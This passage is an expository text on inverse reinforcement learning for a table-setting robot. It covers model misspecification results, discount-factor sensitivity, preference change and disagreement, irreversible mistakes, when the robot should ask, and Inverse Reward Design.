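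The result is less alarming for table setting. People often agree when they judge each other's intentions, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share such assumptions. A robot can adopt some of them too, but they will be only roughly true, so it matters how far off they can be before the robot infers the wrong rules.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

Whether a wrong assumption about the person matters depends on what the robot needs to know. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless for the standard models. A robot that uses the softmax model still finds the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, but one that assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

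Suppose a person who wants the vase in cell 6 puts it there 40% of the time and in cell 7 35% of the time. With enough demonstrations, the robot will correctly infer cell 6. But if the person habitually reaches too far and the vase lands in cell 7 most often, the robot will infer cell 7, and further demonstrations will strengthen that wrong inference.

The robot needs a more accurate model to rank every possible policy correctly than to find only the best one. The full ranking matters if a serving dish already occupies the best cell and the robot has to use the next best. A wrong value of β is the only error in the softmax model that still leaves this ranking correct.

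This seems to conflict with Brown and Niekum's noise test, in which a β of 50 made the robot underestimate its possible loss. However, Skalse and Abate assume the robot has seen enough behaviour to know exactly how often the person does each thing. With only a few demonstrations, β determines how much the robot infers from each one, so a wrong value can cause false confidence even if it would do no lasting harm were the person to keep demonstrating.

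Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), although in 2022 they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct reward. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the difference between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more.

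The bonus function h from Rawat and Rust's construction helps to explain why. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the person's is 0.91. To the robot, adding

0.90 × (expected h of the next state) − h(current state)

to the reward makes no difference to behaviour. For the person, the bonus would cancel only if the first number were 0.91. The robot's version therefore leaves behind a penalty of 0.01 × h for entering each state. If h is 1,000 in some state, the penalty is 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. Since h can be as large as one likes, no discount factor is close enough to be safe.

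Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about what each action leads to. They also show that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward, which is a concern whenever a robot estimates that behaviour from a small sample.

These worst-case results show that a large error is possible, not that it is common. They also apply less to the vase, because a single placement has no later states to discount and a model with thirteen weights cannot represent an arbitrary function h. The 2022 paper notes that the negative results may not hold when the robot considers only a restricted set of rewards, and the 2024 paper adds that the true reward has to be in that set. A small hypothesis space therefore protects the robot from errors caused by h, but exposes it to errors caused by leaving out something that matters, such as the candle.

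Researchers have tried to make models of human behaviour more realistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that allow for risk aversion or for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. Some researchers have instead tried to learn the model of the person from data, but they ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

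### Convenience, change and disagreement

Suppose a person wants the vase at the far right of the table, but a chair blocks cells 7 to 11, so they put it in cell 6. If the robot assumes that all eleven cells were available, the placement looks like a preference for the centre. But "as far right as possible" explains it just as well, which the robot would see if it knew about the chair. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that when robots are wrong about which options a person had, the consequences are sometimes catastrophic.

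The robot could record what the person was able to reach, or ask for another demonstration after someone has moved the chair. Pictures also help, because a person can choose one with the vase in cell 11 without stretching. None of these methods would reveal a more personal convenience, such as putting the plates down first because they are heavy.

Preferences can also change, but the posterior gives an old demonstration as much weight as a new one. Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations of the centre rule, each with the cup in a place that distinguishes the centre rule from the cup rule, and then switches to the cup rule. The robot will need ten demonstrations of the cup rule to make the two rules equally probable and an eleventh to make the cup rule more probable.

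One remedy is to reduce the weight of every old demonstration by a fifth each time a new one arrives. The cup rule then becomes the most likely after three demonstrations. But useful evidence also loses weight. If the person sets a festive table once a year, last year's demonstrations will have almost no weight by the time the robot needs them.

Asking a question can affect the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values. They also cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A robot that asks "Should the vase be in the centre?" may therefore get a different answer if it asks about the candle first, and it's not obvious which answer the robot should treat as the preference.

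A robot that attributes two people's demonstrations to one person can mistake their disagreement for carelessness, even though each has a clear preference. Suppose one person follows the centre rule and another follows the cup rule, and each gives two demonstrations that distinguish the rules. If the robot attributes all four demonstrations to one person, it assigns a probability of 0.35 to each of these rules and 0.30 to "anywhere". If it keeps a separate posterior for each person, it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right rule for each.

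That solves the inference, but the robot still has to decide where to put the vase when both people come to dinner. If the two rules call for different cells, a cell in between satisfies neither person. The robot could alternate between the rules or follow whoever is hosting, but it can't derive a fair procedure from demonstrations of what each person wants, so the household has to choose one. Experiments often avoid this issue. Bobu and colleagues, in their study of corrections, gave every participant the same goal so that differences in personal taste wouldn't affect the comparison.

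### Mistakes that nobody can undo

These errors matter less when someone can correct the result. If the robot lays a spoon on the wrong side, the person can move it, and the robot learns from a mistake that did little harm. But a correction comes too late to prevent the damage if the robot knocks over a glass.

If a robot puts medicine in the wrong drawer, nobody may notice, because the kitchen looks tidy. The person could miss a dose, or a child could find the tablets. A robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval would also become more confident in its mistake. Whether a mistake is reversible therefore depends on how soon someone is likely to see it, as well as on whether they can put the object back.

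A robot that takes its posterior at face value will be too bold with valuable objects. After the two varied demonstrations, it gives the cup rule a probability of 0.011. If asking a question counts as a loss of 1, it should ask only when a mistake would count as a loss of more than 92. But that calculation assumes that the person's rule is one of the three candidates. In the fridge study by Wang and colleagues, none of the proposed rules matched the true preference in 11 of 100 cases. Suppose the robot applies that figure here and assumes, pessimistically, that its placement is wrong whenever the rule is missing. The chance of a mistake is then

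0.11 + 0.89 × 0.011 = 0.12,

and the robot should ask whenever a mistake would count as a loss of more than about 8. It would still lay the spoon without asking, but it would ask about an ordinary vase as well as an heirloom.

The 11% comes from a different task and a different method of generating rules, so it shows only how much the allowance matters. The figure can't be estimated from a household's own demonstrations, because they may fit the wrong rule perfectly. A manufacturer could estimate the figure by checking how often robots in other homes lacked the right rule.

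The form of the question also matters. If the robot asks whether the vase belongs in the centre or beside the cup, neither option is correct for a person who follows the candle rule. Asking where the vase should go tonight lets the person point to cell 9. The robot can then place the vase correctly, but it still won't know why the vase belongs there or where to put it when the candle moves again.

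### Caution in unfamiliar scenes

A robot can be more careful when the scene differs from those it learned from, instead of applying the same allowance every evening. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for robots whose reward function comes from an engineer. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The reward works when she tests it on terrain with only grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought to mention, and drives straight through it.

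Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and to interpret it in light of the terrain she had in mind. They assume that

The probability of a written reward, given the true reward, is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment).

Here β represents how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so the robot's behaviour there is equally good whether the engineer hates lava or doesn't mind it. The written reward provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was in the prior. It therefore plans cautiously, avoiding places that would be very bad under some of the rewards it still considers possible.

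The exact calculation is difficult because it has to compare the written reward with every other reward the engineer might have written. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as expert demonstrations, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. β then acts as the number of demonstrations.

Another of their examples closely resembles the one with the vase and candle. During training, two sensors always agree about which cells are targets. In the test environment, one sensor classifies some cells as targets while the other classifies them as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally relies on one sensor and heads for those cells. The cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors classify as a target. In the vase example, "centre" and "three cells right of the candle" give the same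 cell as long as the candle is in cell 3. A robot that can represent both rules would notice that they give different cells once the candle is in cell 6. No cell then satisfies both rules, so the robot should ask.

The robot may not need a ready-made candle feature for this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested versions in which the robot had no built-in indicator for lava, only raw measurements of each cell. It still avoided the lava by reasoning about those measurements and planning cautiously. However, these were simulations on a grid, and the unfamiliar terrain was dangerous, so they did not show whether the robot would also avoid something new but harmless, such as a carpet.

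The main objection to this kind of caution is that the robot would ask too often, because a dinner table is almost never exactly as it was before. Suppose the table holds ten objects that have nothing to do with the vase, and each has a 10% chance of being somewhere new on a given evening. At least one will have moved on about 65% of evenings, so a robot that asks whenever the scene is unfamiliar would interrupt the household on most of them.

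A robot that considers only the worst case can always find a rule under which the place it has chosen is badly wrong. If leaving the vase to the person is only a small inconvenience, doing nothing will always seem safer, and the same reasoning would keep the robot from laying even a spoon.

Part of the solution is to limit this caution to objects for which a mistake is serious. The robot can put spoons in unfamiliar arrangements and see whether anyone moves them. It can also ask about an object instead of a particular placement, for example, "Does it matter where the candle is?" It has to ask this only once per object, so ten objects would require ten questions. Some answers will be wrong because people don't always notice the patterns they follow, as Cuellar and colleagues' study suggests.

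The person can also state what they want separately for different occasions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot combines these rewards, treating each as evidence about the same underlying reward. The researchers found that this was less work for designers and led to better performance. For the vase, the person might say "in the middle" for the usual table and "further to the right, in cell 9" for the evening when the candle is in cell 6. The person doesn't give the candle as the reason, but the two instructions together rule out "always in the centre" as the rule. The robot would still have to be able to consider the candle to find the right rule.
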